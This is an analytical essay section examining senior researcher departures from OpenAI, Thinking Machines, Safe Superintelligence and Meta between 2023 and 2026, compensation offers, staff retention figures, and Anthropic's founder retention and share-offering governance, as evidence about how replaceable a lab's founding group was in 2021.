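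## Frontier labs that lost senior researchers from 2023 to 2026

After 2023, frontier labs began losing senior people to one another and to new companies. These departures are a closer comparison for AI engineers than the cases of stock-market analysts and German physicists, because they involved the same kind of work as GPT-3 and sometimes the same people. But they happened during a boom in AI spending, which makes it hard to see how much each one set a lab back.

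### OpenAI's losses in 2024

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Over the next thirteen months, the company lost most of its best-known research leaders.

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy | Founding member and researcher | February | His own education start-up, later Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | May | Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded |
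| Jan Leike | Head of alignment | May | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, led work on training after pretraining | August | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | September | Thinking Machines, which she co-founded |
| Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | September | No other frontier laboratory at first |
| Barret Zoph | Vice president of research | September | Thinking Machines, then back to OpenAI |
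| Alec Radford | Lead author of the first GPT models | December | Independent research |

OpenAI again promoted people it already had. Jakub Pachocki, who had led GPT-4's pretraining, succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Mark Chen, who was first author on the Codex paper, became head of research. OpenAI took less risk with them than it had in 2021, when it needed a nearly new team for its largest training runs.

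OpenAI kept releasing new models. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon adopted the approach. OpenAI released o3, a stronger model of the same kind, in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August.

Most of these models are weak evidence of the effect of the departures. OpenAI released the o1 preview about two weeks before Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced they were leaving, and it listed Sutskever among the contributors. Codex had the same problem in 2021, because the founding group had helped build it before resigning. GPT-6 Astra is a fairer test because OpenAI released it in September 2026, two years after Murati left, which is similar to the gap of a little over two years between Dario Amodei's departure and GPT-4.

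OpenAI lost ground to its competitors. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that by June 2025 Anthropic's newest models beat OpenAI's and Google's best on important software engineering tests. But a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic both weakens OpenAI and strengthens Anthropic, and Anthropic had also raised billions of dollars by then. The narrowing gap therefore overstates how much worse OpenAI had become.

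### Gwern's prediction

The writer Gwern thought the damage would take years to show. In *Is OpenAI OK?*, an essay begun after Sutskever left in May 2024 and later extended, Gwern recalls hearing about the departures to Anthropic in 2021 and wondering whether "the elves have left Middle Earth".

Gwern argues that OpenAI succeeded around 2020 because of what he calls taste, the ability to pick the right research bet before others recognize it. OpenAI had fewer resources than DeepMind, Google Brain or Facebook's lab, but it bet on scaling just as scaling began to work. He credits Radford, Sutskever, Kaplan, Christiano, Dario Amodei and Karpathy. Only Radford and Sutskever were still at OpenAI in early 2021. Karpathy, who had left for Tesla in 2017, returned in 2023, and all six had left by the end of 2024.

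Gwern continues that once someone has shown that larger models work, any rich company can go on building them. OpenAI could therefore look successful for a long time and report ever larger financial figures, yet still miss the next important idea. He thinks that either the departures don't matter much and OpenAI stays ahead, or OpenAI is already in decline and nobody has noticed, with few possibilities in between.

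He also warns companies against driving out safety researchers. Training on human feedback, which OpenAI's safety team helped develop, made chatbots far more useful, so a company that loses its safety staff may also lose future capabilities. If he is right, any estimate of what OpenAI's products lost should include the founding group's safety work.

Gwern's essay gives no date by which the decline should be visible, but some of its claims can be checked. He doubted that OpenAI had enough ideas for a GPT-6, and OpenAI has since released one. Reasoning models were arguably the next important idea, and OpenAI was the first to release a major one. Gwern had said that this research, then known only through rumours, might be great. He added that many of the people behind OpenAI's recent lines of research had already left or had never worked there. It is therefore still unclear whether OpenAI can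 find another important idea.

OpenAI has not stayed clearly ahead, though. In late October 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next releases. He also thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter and that Astra was impressive. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the market lead for long. Gwern considered this middle ground unlikely.

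OpenAI might have lost its lead even if it had kept all its old staff. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. When methods spread that fast, any leader's advantage shrinks, whether or not its judgement has got worse. Gwern's explanation also has to fit the timing of GPT-4. He suspects that OpenAI's "magic" wore off after it finished training that model in August 2022, about twenty months after Amodei left. Either the founding group's judgement was not essential to GPT-4, or the group still influenced OpenAI's work that long after leaving.

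### Thinking Machines

Murati's company, Thinking Machines, is the closest parallel to Anthropic, because she also left OpenAI and took a team with her. It had about 60 people when she announced it in February 2025, including 20 from OpenAI, according to Reuters sources cited by Nolan. In July it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large round, in 2021.

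Anthropic kept its founders, but Thinking Machines soon began losing its own. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* that co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. Two more co-founders, Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, along with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the startup's founding team. Reports that two other researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI, followed a day later.

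The two companies disagree about Zoph's exit. Murati told staff she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to the technology publication Core Memory. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, wrote to her own staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he might leave, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. Simo said that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns and that the hiring had been in progress for several weeks. Neither company would discuss the matter on the record with Kahn and Goldman.

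The departures can't show how well Thinking Machines replaces its leaders, because by January 2026 it had produced little to compare later work with. It had released some research on training methods and one product, Tinker, which helps developers adapt existing models, but it had not yet released a large model of its own.

Kahn and Goldman suggest several reasons why people left. New laboratories can't match the cash that Google, Meta and OpenAI pay, their shares are riskier, and they may struggle to get enough chips. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff said money was the main reason for the departures, and described earlier frustration over the company's unclear product plans. The researcher also suggested that Simo wanted to hurt Murati's fundraising, but this claim deserves little weight because the source is anonymous and comes from one side of the rivalry.

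The moves are better evidence about next-best options. Everyone whose destination Kahn and Goldman report went to OpenAI or Meta, rather than to a university or a nonprofit. Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI about as easily as Tom Brown had in 2018. If Anthropic had failed to raise money in 2021, several of its engineers could probably have gone back too, although they would have had to work under leaders some of their friends no longer trusted.

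Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is harder to interpret. It raised $1 billion in 2024, lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta and had released no model by January 2026, so outsiders had nothing to judge. But Sutskever had said the company might release nothing until it made a fundamental advance in safety, so the lack of a product may be deliberate.

### Meta's hiring drive

After its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, Meta tried to buy in a few months the kind of research group other companies had built over years. That summer it invested more than $14 billion in the data company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new "superintelligence" group, and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and smaller laboratories. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became the group's chief scientist.

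Hiring researchers from other labs adds little to the field because it doesn't increase the number of people who can train a very large model. Jack Rae, for example, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, returned to Google, and then joined Meta in 2025.

The hiring did not quickly put Meta in the lead. In October 2026, more than a year after the drive began, Yeni Şafak named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies competing for the lead in paid models. This is weak evidence about the researchers, because Meta was known for models that anyone could download, and it reorganised its AI work as the new people arrived. Groysberg and his colleagues found that stock analysts did worse after moving without their teammates, and Meta's recruits came from many teams. Managers also had to integrate them with existing staff who earned far less.

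The labs that lost senior researchers did not collapse. OpenAI released GPT-5 only weeks after the first resignations, too soon for them to have affected it, but by September 2026 it had also released Astra. OpenAI was much larger in 2025 than in 2021, so losing even a dozen researchers removed a smaller share of its expertise than the departure of Anthropic's founding group had.

### Offers of $10 million and $100 million

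Few pay figures from these years are as well documented as those in OpenAI's early tax returns. The largest come from anonymous sources or people with a reason to exaggerate.

| Reported pay | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| More than $10 million a year for some top OpenAI researchers | Reuters, relying on unnamed sources, as cited by Nolan |
| Retention bonuses of over $2 million, plus $20 million or more in shares, to keep OpenAI staff from joining Sutskever | The same |
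| Signing bonuses of $100 million from Meta | Altman, speaking publicly in June 2025 about a competitor |
| Meta packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions | Press reports summarised by Kahn and Goldman |

The billion-dollar figure mainly concerns Tulloch. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta made him an offer that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years if its shares did extremely well, but Meta disputed the report. Such totals also combine promised cash with shares whose future value is unknown. Even so, several outlets independently reported offers worth tens of millions of dollars, so top pay had almost certainly risen far above its 2021 level.

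Meanwhile, companies were hiring in large numbers. Anthropic grew from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later, according to Fortune. Mowshowitz, citing the company's share-offering documents, gives a figure of about 5,300 for the end of September 2026. Many of these employees work in sales and customer support, but a company could not grow that fast if everyone it needed were as scarce as the people Meta was trying to hire.

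The most likely explanation is that, as in 2021, higher pay attracts trained staff much faster than it increases the number of people who have led very large training runs. When several rich companies want the same few people, the extra money mostly raises those people's pay. If equally good candidates had been plentiful, Meta could have hired twenty of them at $5 million each instead of offering one person $100 million.

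However, high pay does not show that the next-best candidate is much worse. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, put Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at $7.3 billion. A researcher who makes that computing one percent more productive is worth about $73 million a year to the company. If the best available replacement did everything else equally well but did not find that one percent, replacement quality measured by the laboratory's total output would be almost 1, and the company would still have reason to pay tens of millions of dollars for the better person. In 2021 the same one percent was worth much less, because OpenAI's main backing was a $1 billion investment spread over several years.

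Companies may also pay for a recruit's knowledge of a rival's methods, or to weaken the rival, so an offer can exceed the value of the recruit's own work.

### Anthropic's founders are still there

All seven founders were still at Anthropic in early December 2026, nearly six years after they started it. The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires* lists Dario Amodei as chief executive, Daniela Amodei as president, Brown as head of compute, Kaplan as chief scientist, McCandlish as chief architect, Clark as head of public benefit and Olah as head of interpretability research. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) gives matching roles for Clark and Kaplan. By contrast, only three of OpenAI's eleven founders remained there by late 2024.

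The founders have unusually strong reasons to stay. Forbes, cited by The Week, valued each founder's stake at more than $20 billion after Anthropic went public that month. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the seven sold 23.6 million shares at $83 a share, an average of about $280 million per founder and less than 2 percent of what they own.

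Shares don't fully explain why founders stay, since Zoph and Metz gave up founders' stakes in a company worth $12 billion. But their company had little to sell, and Anthropic's value was rising steeply. The friendships among Anthropic's founders predate the company and may also have helped keep the group together.

Staff retention is harder to measure. Nolan reports estimates from the venture-capital firm SignalFire that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

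The yearly departure rate implied by Anthropic's 80 percent retention depends on whom SignalFire counted. If it counted everyone hired within the two years, and hiring was steady, about 21 percent of new staff were leaving each year. If it checked people two years after each had joined, only about 11 percent were leaving each year. The first method also makes retention look higher at fast-growing companies, because many of their recruits have had only a few months to leave. Either way, OpenAI's staff were leaving more than one and a half times as fast as Anthropic's.

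Even at the lower rate of 11 percent, the chance that all seven founders would stay for almost six years would be about 1 percent if they had decided independently. The founders are not typical employees, so their loyalty is weak evidence about whether Anthropic can keep everyone else.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. If these ratios compare numbers of moves, they partly reflect the companies' sizes. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, four times as many would move to Anthropic as to OpenAI even if every engineer were equally likely to switch. Anthropic was also growing quickly and had more vacancies to fill. The figures date from before Meta's hiring drive was fully under way.

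Some prominent recruits left Anthropic soon after joining. Schulman came from OpenAI in August 2024 and went to Thinking Machines about six months later. Tom Blomfield, who co-founded the British bank Monzo, announced in July 2026 that he was taking a compute role at Anthropic and had left by 25 November, according to Tech.eu's *Tom Blomfield has left Anthropic after less than six months* (2026). Neither stayed long enough for much to depend on him. Anthropic's arrivals outnumber these quick departures and include Leike, the OpenAI co-founder Durk Kingma, Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby from Google and, in 2026, Karpathy.

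### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. The risks it described included failing to keep key staff, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks. These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic could not replace a particular researcher, because companies include them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz describes prospectuses as mostly repetitive boilerplate.

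Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The share goes to a company whose first members are the seven founders. An independent trust chooses a majority of the board. If fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

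Any three founders are enough to keep the group's control, so four could leave. The founders are therefore interchangeable for voting. The arrangement protects the company's aims, which a hired successor might not share, but it has no bearing on whether somebody else could run Brown's data centres or lead Kaplan's research.

The listing will also make retention easier to judge. Kahn and Goldman noted in January 2026 that the prospect of a listing gave staff at Anthropic and OpenAI a large payday to wait for. Anthropic's employees have now reached it, and those who stay once they can sell their shares freely will show a stronger preference for the work.

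### How far the later cases apply to 2021

By 2024 many times more people had hands-on experience of very large training runs than in early 2021, so OpenAI had far more candidates to replace Sutskever or Zoph than it had when Brown left. This difference alone makes the later cases overstate how replaceable the founding group was. Competition for researchers had the opposite effect, because in 2024 OpenAI had to outbid many rich employers for a successor, whereas in 2021 only a handful of companies wanted such people, which made it easier to recruit from DeepMind and Google.

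OpenAI lost a working team in 2021, when most of Anthropic's founding group moved to the new company within about ten weeks. The leaders who left OpenAI in 2024 went mainly as individuals, over several months, to at least three companies.

The comparison has also begun to change because a laboratory in 2026 can cover part of a missing engineer's work with its own models. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, as quoted by Nolan, that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research. OpenAI had no comparable models in January 2021, six months before it published Codex.

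The later start-ups do suggest that failing to raise money in 2021 might only have delayed Anthropic by two or three years. Sutskever and Murati each raised at least $1 billion within about a year of leaving OpenAI, before releasing a model. If Dario Amodei had spent those years at Google or in a small research organisation, he could probably have started a large laboratory in 2023 or 2024. But investors gave new laboratories so much money partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had already shown what one could become, so without Anthropic the money might have been harder to raise.
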